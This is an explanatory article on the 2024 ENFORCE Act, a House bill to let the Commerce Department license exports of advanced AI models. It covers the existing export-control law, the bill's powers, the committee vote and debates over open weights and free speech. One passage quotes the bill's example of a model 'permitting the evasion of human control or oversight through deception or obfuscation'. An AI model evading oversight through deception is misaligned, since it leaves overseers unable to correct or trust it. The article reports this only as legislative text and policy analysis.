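# The ENFORCE Act and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's attempt to bring AI models under export control

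## Export controls on AI before May 2024: chips were covered, models mostly were not

The Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, H.R. 8315, was a 2024 US House bill that would have given the Commerce Department explicit authority to require licenses for exporting certain AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

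The committee handles export control law in the House. It voted at a markup, the meeting where a committee debates, amends and votes on a bill. A bill dies if it has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress, and supporters must introduce a new one to try again.

The sponsors' case rested on the claim that the government could stop an American company from shipping advanced AI chips to China but had no clear power to stop the same company from sending China an AI model. That was close to right under the rules in force in spring 2024. It is less certain whether the gap came from the statute or from the Commerce Department's choice not to use it.

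### How a file becomes an export

Several agencies share US export control. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that BIS issues its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A core part of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, which covers items that need a license to go to some or all countries. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum of July 2024, puts the number of entries at more than 3,000.

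A license is the government's permission for a particular export. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments before approving or denying the application. Under the licensing provisions in the U.S. Code (2023), BIS may not charge a fee, and Congress urged it to decide most cases within 30 days.

Most exports don't need a license. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of US origin abroad, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns exporters in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* not to confuse being "subject to the EAR" with needing a license. An item subject to the EAR needs a license only if another rule requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. Items under BIS jurisdiction but absent from the control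 list are labeled EAR99, and companies can send most of them to most places without a license. An AI model that matched no entry on the list was EAR99, so BIS had jurisdiction over it but ordinarily required no license.

These controls also cover items that aren't physical objects. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for ECRA defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and an "export" includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner." Uploading a file to a server in Shanghai is therefore an export, just as shipping a crate there is. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, and the regulations call this a deemed export. The rules fit less well when a customer abroad types questions into a model that stays on an American server, because the customer gets answers but no copy of the model. *Did the US Government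 Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) raises this difficulty.

### Why the weights matter separately from the chips

The file holds the model's weights. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs." To train a model, developers run large amounts of data through specialised chips, often thousands of them for weeks or months, and adjust the weights until the model performs well.

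Chips are scarce, expensive and physical, so a government that controls their sale can slow the training of advanced models in another country. Chip controls do much less to keep that country from using a model that a developer trains in California and then transfers there. Anyone who has the model's weights can make exact copies at almost no cost, run them on far fewer chips than training required, and modify them, for instance by training away the safeguards.

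How easily a model's weights can spread depends on whether the developer releases them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and usually sells access to the model over the internet, as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did with their leading models in 2024. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those Meta was releasing.

The EAR already left open-weight models uncontrolled. Under *Published*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting them on a public website is enough. LawAI's memorandum concludes that BIS generally cannot use the EAR to restrict the publication or export of free and open-source software.

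This exclusion for published material is a BIS regulation, and BIS has made exceptions to it before. Some encryption software stays under the EAR after publication, as do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use to make a gun. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights, but it would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption code as prior restraints on speech. LawAI thought the government might have a better argument with weights, because they instruct a computer and no human can read them, but it also described the law as very uncertain. Closed models are much easier to control, because BIS can put private, proprietary software on the control list much as it does physical goods, usually without a serious free-speech objection.

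### What BIS could already do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used its powers over hardware aggressively. On October 7, 2022, it issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), the rule that became the foundation of US chip policy toward China. BIS said the aim was to keep advanced computing out of weapons programs, military modernization and human rights abuses. The rule added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the control list, and required licenses for items going to supercomputer and semiconductor projects in China. It also extended BIS's jurisdiction to more chips made abroad and restricted chip-making equipment.

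Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then altered its A100 and H100 chips to fall below the limits and sold the altered versions in China. In October 2023 BIS restricted those too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted by LawAI, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day," which she could do under existing law.

LawAI found one narrow entry for AI software on the control list, covering programs for training neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, which is useful for drones. Cremean also describes the AI software controls as few and narrow, and suggests that agencies held back because they expected most such controls to be ineffective. If that is right, agencies left models uncontrolled at least as much because of a policy judgment as because they lacked the power to control them.

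The statute gives this reading some support. Under section 1753 of ECRA (*Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code), the president controls the export of "items" under US jurisdiction. The definition of an item includes software and technology, and there is no exception for AI. When ECRA was new, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* that BIS "has always had the authority to impose unilateral controls on items."

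Congress had also created a process for controlling new technologies. Section 1758 of ECRA sets up an ongoing process, led by the president, in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also allow public comment. Once they identify a technology, Commerce must set appropriate controls and at least require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. So if the agencies had identified advanced AI models through this process, Commerce would ordinarily have had to require a license for exporting them to China.

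Section 1758, however, bars Commerce from using it to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title of the U.S. Code, which lists exemptions from the president's emergency economic powers. Those exemptions include "information" and "informational materials." LawAI considered it unsettled whether transferring model weights abroad would fall within them, so a company fighting a license requirement under section 1758 could have argued that its weights were informational materials.

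BIS could also stop exports of items that were not on the control list. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how. An exporter needs a license for any item, however ordinary, if it knows the item will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter that deliberately avoids finding out is not exempt. BIS can restrict exports to specific foreign companies by putting them on its Entity List. It can also notify a single company that a particular transaction needs a license, with immediate effect, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. CSET gave the example of a foreign firm about to pass an American AI model to another buyer overseas. If BIS saw a risk that the buyer would use the model to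 develop a missile, it could tell the firm to apply for a license, and would probably refuse it.

These tools apply only when the use or the recipient is suspicious. They would not have covered the sale of a general-purpose model to a Chinese technology company that was not on any list and had no apparent connection to weapons.

The law was tightest on people. US persons controls are rules on what Americans and American companies may do or support anywhere in the world, even where no controlled item changes hands. Section 1753 confines them to activities relating to:

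- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making the precursors of chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

The last entry covered only military intelligence services until Congress widened it in December 2022. A companion provision, section 1754(d), requires Americans to get a license for a broad range of support, from design to repair, but only for the weapons and nuclear items on the list. Neither section covered an American researcher who joined a Chinese laboratory to train a general-purpose model, unless the work served one of the listed purposes.

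BIS had already stretched its power over US persons in October 2022, when it required licenses for Americans who help produce advanced semiconductors in China. It relied on its authority over support that "could involve" the listed end uses. CSET noted that this put chip-making on the same legal footing as nuclear weapons and missiles, and called the wisdom of doing so "a critical topic of debate." BIS might have tried the same reasoning on AI laboratories, though the link between the work and a weapon would have been less direct. The limits on this power mattered more because US persons controls can apply even when the underlying software is open source, while the exclusion for published software prevents BIS from controlling the software itself.

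### The gap the sponsors claimed

In its summary of the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee acknowledged that BIS could stop exports of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them, but said BIS lacked "the clear legal authority to control the transfer of the AI systems themselves." As a result, the committee said, an American company could sell its most powerful system to China "without having to even apply for a license." Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee and led the bill, made the same contrast between hardware and software in the committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control*. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic sponsor, went further and said that national security officials did "not have the authority necessary" to keep dangerous AI systems from the Chinese Communist Party and its military.

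The committee's example was accurate for an ordinary sale to a buyer not on any list. But the committee overstated the problem when it warned in its summary that such sales could threaten national security "with no way for BIS to respond." BIS could respond through the weapons rules, the Entity List and its power to notify individual companies.

Lawyers who read the bill at the time were cautious about whether BIS already had the authority to control AI systems. Johnson, Galan and colleagues at Snell & Wilmer wrote that without the bill BIS "arguably lacks the authority to regulate AI systems." Fenwick, another law firm, pointed out in *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024) that BIS could already regulate emerging technologies under ECRA, and described the bill as a response to a "perceived gap."

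The claim that BIS lacked authority over AI models was strongest for controls on US persons, because the statute has a closed list of what these can cover and AI is not on it. The claim was weaker for exports of closed models, since ECRA covers software and technology in general terms. BIS later acted on the broader reading of its authority, first in a January 2025 rule on the weights of advanced closed models and then in June 2026, when it briefly cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) calls the June action the first use of export controls for such a purpose. Explicit authority from Congress would still be more useful to BIS than a plausible reading of existing law, particularly if an affected company is willing to go to court.

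On May 8, 2024, the day the sponsors introduced the bill, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of closed models, using whatever authority it already had. The story, reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024), cited three people familiar with the matter. Government and private researchers worried that adversaries could use such models for cyberattacks or to create biological weapons. At the time, nothing stopped OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic from selling them to almost anyone without government oversight. One source expected any control to target Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

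To decide which models to cover, officials might use the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to Commerce once the computing power used to train a model passed a set level. No released model was thought to have reached that level, though the research institute Epoch AI judged Google's Gemini Ultra to be close. A control based on it would probably have applied only to future models. The department was far from formally proposing a rule. It could issue one only under powers Congress had already granted, so the officials working on it presumably thought ECRA covered closed models, or at least that the argument was worth making.

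## What the bill would have allowed, and the committee vote of May 22, 2024

The ENFORCE Act would have settled much of this doubt by explicitly adding AI systems to ECRA. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), as introduced on May 8, was a short bill that would have defined which AI systems it covered, given the president two new powers over them, and reworded one sentence of an older emergency law.

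### Which systems the bill covered

The bill defined an AI system as "any software or hardware implementation of artificial intelligence," including weights. That definition covers spam filters as well as the most advanced chatbots, but the bill's new powers over AI applied only to systems that met the narrower definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system."

An interim test would have applied from the day the bill became law. It took in any system that performed very well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to US national security and foreign policy, and it gave three examples:

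- substantially lowering the barrier for experts or non-experts to design, make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction
- enabling cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Unlike the weapons and hacking examples, which concern what a buyer might do with a model, the example about human control concerns what a model might do by itself. That danger exists wherever the model runs, including in California.

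The bill introduced its list of harms with the words "such as by." In a letter sent the day before the vote, the ACLU (2024) and three other advocacy groups read those words to mean that the harms were "merely examples," which is the natural reading. BIS could therefore have treated a model as covered because of some other serious risk, such as an unusual capability for mass surveillance.

A model qualified if it "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" a dangerous ability, even if it had safeguards. Disregarding safeguards makes sense for weights, since a buyer who holds them can train the safeguards away. But the bill did not say how much modification counted. Both a week of cheap additional training and a year of retraining by a government with its own weapons data are foreseeable, and if the latter counted, a great many ordinary models would have met the test. The test also covered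 models whose dangerous abilities nobody had yet demonstrated, if they resembled or performed as well as models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly.

In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, traced the bill's definition of covered AI systems to the "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Unlike the order, the bill had no computing threshold, so a developer could not have checked a figure to see whether its model was covered.

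Commerce would have had 365 days from enactment to replace the interim test with regulations, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and would then have had to update the definition as necessary. The bill required Commerce to weigh "technical and non-technical factors," including those that would best promote national security, but not to keep the three examples or even the phrase "serious risk." The final definition could therefore have been much broader or narrower than the one in the bill. If Commerce had missed the deadline, the interim test would have stayed in force.

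The sponsors presented the bill's scope as narrow. In their announcement, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024), they promised that BIS would gain no authority over "existing systems or advanced systems that do not threaten national security." The bill's text did not exempt every model already on the market, if that is what the sponsors meant. It had no cutoff date, so an older model that met the test would have fallen within its scope like any other.

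### The two powers, and the choice not to use them

The first power, created by amending section 1753 of ECRA, would have let the president control what US persons do anywhere in the world in relation to "specific covered artificial intelligence systems." Controls on US persons were limited to a closed list of weapons and military services, and the bill would have added AI to that list. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) suggested that BIS could use this power to require top American labs to carry out security checks before collaborating with AI labs linked to the Chinese military.

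The second power, an addition to section 1754(d), would have let the president require a US person to get a license before exporting a covered system, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country. The president could also have required a license for "other activities that may support" the design, development, production, use or operation of a covered system, and for services relating to such a system. Both powers would have extended beyond AI to emerging and foundational technologies that the agencies had identified under section 1758.

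Most of this language copied what section 1754(d) already provided for nuclear devices, missiles and the other listed weapons items. The important difference is that under the U.S. Code the president "shall" require a license for weapons, while the bill used "may" for AI, so BIS could have chosen not to require licenses for AI at all. The drafters also put AI systems in a separate paragraph, so they would not have been subject to section 1754(f), which requires Commerce to refuse any application that would make a material contribution to one of the listed weapons items. BIS could therefore have approved every AI application it received.

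The bill's only firm requirement was to write and maintain the definition. Supporters and critics agreed that using the other powers was optional. Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat and one of the original sponsors, spoke of "discretionary authority," and SIIA, which urged the committee not to advance the bill, called the authority "permissive." An administration could have left the powers unused or started licensing on the first day.

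The remaining legal obstacle was section 1754(b) of ECRA, which bars BIS from controlling the export of anything that the president may not restrict under section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Section 203(b) protects "informational materials," and the same protection limits section 1758. The protection has an exception for material that the government already controls for export, but that exception referred to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ECRA had replaced. The bill would have changed the reference to section 1754 of ECRA.

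This change went further than updating an outdated reference, which is how the committee's summary presented it. Under the old wording, some controls triggered the exception only to the extent that they promoted nonproliferation or antiterrorism policies. The new wording dropped that condition, so anything BIS controlled under section 1754 would have lost the protection.

The drafting was also circular. IEEPA would have protected informational materials unless BIS controlled them under section 1754, but section 1754(b) would still have stopped BIS from controlling anything IEEPA protected. A court would probably have sided with BIS, since otherwise the amendment would have achieved very little, but a company with a valuable contract at stake could have argued that BIS still lacked the authority.

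### One model, four ways of sharing it

Suppose an American lab has a closed model that clearly meets the interim test because it can find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software without human help. A Chinese technology company wants the model. The company isn't on any restricted list and has no known connection to weapons or the military.

**The lab sells the weights.** Under the rules of spring 2024, the lab needed no license because the model matched no entry on the control list. Under the bill, BIS could have required one, either by a general rule or by notifying this lab alone, and could then have refused it or attached conditions. Until BIS acted, the sale would have stayed legal. The sponsors talked about this case most, and the bill's text clearly covers it, apart from the argument over informational materials.

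The new license power would have applied only to US persons. If the Chinese company later passed the weights to a third party, BIS would have had to rely on the conditions of the license or on its older powers over items of US origin.

When a lab sells online access to a model but keeps the weights, it is unclear whether export controls apply under either the old law or the bill. The bill's export provision fits this case badly because no copy of the model crosses a border. The provision on supporting activities fits better, since a lab that runs a covered system for a paying customer is arguably supporting its "use" or "operation," and is certainly performing a service that relates to it. BIS could have based a license requirement on that wording.

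A company would have replied that Congress was dealing with online access in a separate 2024 bill, the Remote Access Security Act. As Cremean describes it, that bill would have extended ECRA to foreigners who reach controlled items over a network. Its existence suggests that some members of Congress thought ordinary export language did not cover such access. The gap was still open in June 2026, when Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a definition of "remote access" to ECRA.

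**An American researcher joins the Chinese company to build a similar model.** The bill would have changed the law most in this case. Existing controls on US persons generally did not cover such a job. Under the bill, BIS could have required a license for activities that may support the "design" or "development" of a covered system, and the definition did not limit covered systems to American ones. IEEPA's protection for informational materials would also have been less of an obstacle, because section 1754(b) restricts only controls on the movement of items.

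The power would have been hard to apply early in a model's development, because a model that the researcher has only begun to design has no capabilities yet. BIS would have had to show that the model could reasonably be expected to become dangerous, and perhaps also that it was a "specific" system and not just a general research program. The power would not have covered foreign nationals who had worked in American labs and then gone home, unless they still counted as US persons.

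A developer could still have posted a model's weights for anyone to download immediately after enactment, because the bill did not repeal the EAR's exclusion for published software. But the bill did not stop BIS from narrowing that exclusion. The new license power extended to "items that are not subject to control" under ECRA's other provisions, which would have given BIS a statutory basis for requiring a license before an American developer put a covered model online. Whether the First Amendment would have allowed such a requirement is a separate question.

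Some developers might not have qualified for the exclusion in the first place. It requires that there be no restrictions on further dissemination, but the ACLU letter pointed out that developers often release "open" models with conditions, such as research use only or a ban on harmful uses. It is uncertain which of these licenses meet the requirement. The groups asked Congress to tell BIS, in the bill or in a committee report, to make sure the exclusion accommodated open AI systems.

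### The markup

Two days after the bill was introduced, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) of May 10 listed it for a markup on May 16, as the first of 15 measures that also included the remote access bill. The committee did not take it up until the following week. The committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) of May 17 added it to a much shorter agenda for May 22, with a bill on arms sales to Israel and a resolution on Afghanistan.

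McCaul opened his case for the bill by comparing AI to the Manhattan Project. In his remarks, published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), he presented the bill as part of the competition with China. He cited a finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China was using commercial AI to prepare its military for a war over Taiwan. He praised BIS for revoking licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to the Chinese company Huawei, a step he called "long overdue," but he called the agency's lack of clear authority over AI systems a dangerous loophole.

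In some of his remarks to the committee, McCaul described the bill more narrowly than its text. He spoke of "military-grade AI systems," but the bill's definition was based on capability and did not require a military purpose. He also said the bill would let BIS write controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models," but the introduced text did not exempt open-source or open-weight models. He may well have expected BIS to leave them alone, and the existing exclusion made that likely at first. However, his remarks would not have bound a later administration.

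McCaul also cited "a recent industry poll" in which 64 percent of respondents, from both parties, supported the bill's key provisions. He did not say who ran the poll, how many people answered or what the questions were, so the figure is weak evidence of public support. It is consistent with a better-documented survey reported by TIME, in which 75 percent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution on AI, ran that survey in late June, too late for it to be the poll McCaul cited.

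The committee approved the bill 43 to 3. LegiScan records that the committee amended the bill, but does not describe the amendments or name the three members who voted no.

Support in the House came from both parties. McCaul had introduced the bill with Wild and the two leaders of the House select committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi. The final count in AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024) was 11 cosponsors, seven Republicans and four Democrats. The other eight were:

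- Republicans Ann Wagner, Joe Wilson, Brian Mast, Michael Lawler, Thomas Kean and Young Kim
- Democrats Brad Sherman and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee

### The revised text of June 7

Just over two weeks after the vote, McCaul filed a revised version as a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. It kept the basic idea but added limits. The new powers would have expired after five years unless Congress renewed them. The revision also called for consultation with industry and academia, which the May text had not mentioned, and it confined the powers to technologies that posed a serious risk. The May text had covered any technology the agencies identified as essential to national security.

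The June text also added a provision for notifying Congress, but made notice optional, which would have been a weak check on an administration that preferred not to give it. It also called for a report on how the Chinese military was using American models. The report could have tested one of the sponsors' central assumptions, that American AI was likely to strengthen China's armed forces. Some of these changes may have begun as committee amendments on May 22, but this is uncertain because LegiScan still lists the introduced version as the bill's latest text.

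The June text would have removed the provision in section 1758 that stops Commerce from using its emerging-technology process to control anything IEEPA protects, including informational materials. This would have helped BIS if the agencies had ever identified advanced models through that process. But a lab that wanted to sell its weights abroad could still have argued in court that they were informational materials, because neither version changed section 1754(b), which applies the same limit to all export controls under that part of ECRA.

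## The argument over controlling models as well as chips, May to November 2024

Few of the bill's critics objected to its aim. The software trade group SIIA told the committee that it appreciated the sponsors' wish to keep dangerous systems from adversaries, and the civil liberties groups mostly wanted protection for published models. But the critics doubted that export licensing could stop software from spreading, and they worried that licensing would harm American developers and researchers.

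### Tracking a file

AI models are harder to control than chips because customs officers can inspect and count chips, while a model's weights fit on a few portable drives and can be sent over the internet. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, told Axios that controls on closed models were unlikely to give the United States the advantage it wanted over China because the software would be too difficult to track. Matthew Eitel wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that even physical products get past export controls. Russia, for example, was still using Western chips to aim missiles and drones at Ukrainian civilians.

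Eitel also pointed to the US government's restrictions on exports of encryption software in the 1990s, which the Clinton administration loosened in 1996. According to the account Eitel quotes, the controls had by then left internet users abroad less secure and hurt American competitiveness, with little evidence that they were achieving their goals. Eitel took the comparison from the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank that had urged the government in March not to restrict open-weight models.

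Encryption is a better precedent for open-weight models than for closed ones. A single graduate student could write an encryption program, but in 2024 only a handful of companies could build a leading AI model, and a few large American companies are much easier to monitor than every programmer online. In September BIS proposed that developers report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it estimated that only a small number of firms had one.

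SIIA rejected the encryption comparison for a different reason. It argued that encryption tools come in finished versions, whereas the AI systems in the bill are "constantly learning and adapting," so a license would be out of date almost at once. It said this was one of the main reasons the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in its 2020 and 2021 reports, had recommended controls on chips and chip-making equipment rather than models. The technical claim is weak, because a model's weights change only when someone trains it further, and a company that sells a copy has to sell a particular version. Frequent updates would have created paperwork, but BIS could have reduced it by licensing whole families of models at once.

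Supporters of the bill focused on commercial deals. On September 18, people from five policy organizations told congressional leaders in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024) that the bill would let BIS stop AI firms from "selling or licensing advanced, dual-use models to adversarial entities." They noted that Chinese firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had already benefited from access to American models. The signers did not explain why such deals would be easier to police, but the reason is fairly clear. A sale involves an American seller, a contract and a payment, and the seller has a lot to lose by breaking the law. If BIS could require the seller to get permission first, it would not have to track the model file around the world.

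That answer covers honest sellers, but not theft or a foreign customer who buys a model lawfully and then passes on a copy. In August the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) had argued for controls on the ground that leading models, however expensive to build, would be "essentially costless to move across borders." For the same reason, a single leak could defeat the controls. Unlike a smuggled chip, which adds only its own computing power, one smuggled copy of the weights gives China the whole model.

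Online access turned out to be easy to cut off, but hard to cut off for only some users. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States," from accessing two Anthropic models. Anthropic shut out every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

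### Whether licensing would help foreign rivals

SIIA's main objection was economic. In its letter of May 16, it argued that licensing would delay or restrict the release of American models, giving an opening to foreign firms, which would not face the same expectations on safety, security and transparency. It said other governments would favor their own companies, and the United States would lose influence over how the world governs AI. SIIA also pointed out that there was no agreed way to measure the risks in the bill, which would have made it hard for a company to predict whether it needed a license.

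SIIA proposed that Congress wait. President Biden's October 2023 executive order already required developers of powerful models to report to the government, and the Commerce Department's new US AI Safety Institute could study those models in depth. Congress could then decide whether to go further. SIIA still held this view on October 29, when it sent congressional leaders a letter, *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), recommending some two dozen AI bills and singling out the ENFORCE Act as one to avoid.

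Reporting would have shown the government what a model could do, but it would not have stopped anyone from exporting it. The proposal also depended on an institute that, as SIIA acknowledged in October, was borrowing money from elsewhere in its parent agency and had far less funding than its British counterpart. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

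Cremean worried more about the bill's breadth. Cremean thought its definition might cover face recognition software both when airports and banks use it to check identities and when armies use it to track people in a war zone. The definition also extended to models that resembled dangerous ones, so it might have covered systems still in development. Their makers would then have had to wait while several agencies reviewed their license applications. Universities could have needed licenses to let foreign students work with controlled models. Cremean suggested controlling the underlying models while letting companies sell applications abroad, or restricting specific uses such as autonomous drones and targeting systems.

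Mittelsteadt expected controls on closed models to shift business within the United States as well, hurting companies such as OpenAI and helping Meta, which released its model weights for free. If he was right, the controls would have helped companies that released models in the way BIS was least able to control.

The coalition replied that strict controls and American leadership often go together. The United States leads in satellites and advanced chips, which it controls fairly strictly, while makers of solar panels and electric vehicles sold their technology to China with few restrictions and lost their designs to Chinese firms. These examples don't separate the effect of export controls from other influences on those industries, including the Chinese subsidies that the coalition itself mentioned.

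Supporters had a better argument, which was that a Chinese firm that acquires an American model avoids the cost of the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train one. City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, therefore concluded that controls on models would probably do more for America's relative position than controls on chips. But it also argued that Chinese firms that build on American models depend on American technology and help spread American standards, and that BIS should give up that benefit only if AI systems became important military technology.

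### Open-weight models

On May 21, the day before the committee voted, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute sent the committee a joint letter. They warned that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, because anything on a public website is available abroad. They said this would hamper researchers and journalists who study how open models treat different demographic groups. They said it would also hamper scientists, who often find open models cheaper, easier to adapt and better suited to reproducible research.

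Custom license terms could have disqualified these models from the published exclusion, which allows no limits on further dissemination. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama, the best-known American open-weight family, but services with more than 700 million users needed a license from Meta, and the terms banned military use, espionage and weapons development. Some AI licenses also limit redistribution, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. A limit on redistribution plainly restricts further dissemination. A ban on certain uses is less clear, because people can still pass the file on, but BIS could argue that dissemination is restricted if every new recipient has to accept the ban. So a developer that used its license to discourage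 misuse might have had a weaker claim to the exclusion than one that attached no conditions. The groups wanted Congress to give BIS an instruction that would protect such developers even as ideas of openness changed.

City Journal called such fears unwarranted. It said that BIS's own rules prohibited it from controlling open-source software, that every power in the bill was discretionary, and that people usually criticized BIS for being too lax. It also said no open-source model was then dangerous enough to qualify. But BIS could rewrite its own rules. The article also listed Chinese firms' free access to Llama among the loopholes the bill would close, and the bill could have closed that one only by restricting open-weight releases.

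In May McCaul told the committee that BIS could control closed systems without affecting open-source models, but he later cited the military use of an open-source model, Llama, as a reason for the bill. On November 1 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, in a story that Dawn ran as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). It described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had further trained an early, fairly small version of Llama on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. McCaul responded on X that the episode showed the need for the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands" (quoted in Meyer, *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, 2024).

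This is hard to reconcile with what he said in May. The Chinese researchers had used weights that Meta gave away, not a closed model they had bought, and Meta could do little to enforce its ban on military use. The bill could have prevented a similar case only if BIS had used it to stop an American company from publishing its weights.

ChatBIT was also weak evidence that China had gained much. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean." The researchers did not say whether anyone was using it, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. Meta had an interest in playing the story down, but supporters of the bill overstated it. John Moolenaar, one of the original sponsors, said that China was using American innovation "to tip the global balance of power" (House Select Committee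 on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2024). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, which studies the Chinese military, told Reuters more cautiously that this was the first substantial evidence of Chinese military experts systematically trying to exploit open models.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) was more direct about what the bill might do. It found this version of Llama "not particularly concerning" because Chinese developers already had models about as good. But it called Meta's plan to keep releasing the weights of ever more powerful models "a grave mistake," and said Meta was lobbying against the bill because BIS might use it to block future releases. In a coalition letter that September, the foundation had told Congress that concern about open-source AI was "unfounded." Critics had good reason to doubt that assurance if the bill's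 supporters hoped it would eventually restrict open weights.

Opponents of restrictions drew the opposite lesson from ChatBIT. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that many countries could afford AI only by building on open models, so if American companies stopped releasing them, those countries would turn to Chinese ones.

By then the government had taken its own position in a report that NTIA published on July 30, after asking for public comments in February and receiving 332. The report concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict current models, but to collect evidence on a range of risks and prepare to act if those risks grew. That evidence would include how long open models took to match the abilities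 of the best closed ones, since that delay is roughly how much warning the government would get before those abilities became openly available.

Both camps could cite this advice. NTIA opposed restrictions for now, but it wanted the government to be able to impose them later, and the ENFORCE Act would have made that easier. NTIA also recognized that developers cannot take weights back after releasing them, and that evidence of a model's danger might appear only after it had been built or released. Those are reasons to settle the government's powers in advance, even if it doesn't use them.

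### Source code, weights and the First Amendment

The civil liberties groups also argued that the bill might violate the First Amendment. They relied on *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had already argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that this reasoning does not extend to model weights. Programmers can read source code, and they use it to explain methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. A model's weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot understand without running the model or analyzing it with other software. Rozenshtein compared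 them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer produces from source code to run a program. In *Bernstein*, an encryption case of the late 1990s, an appeals court protected source code but expressly declined to rule on object code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court ruled again.

Rozenshtein answered the objection that weights do convey information, at least about the model itself, with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to show them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech, because by that standard nearly everything would be speech.

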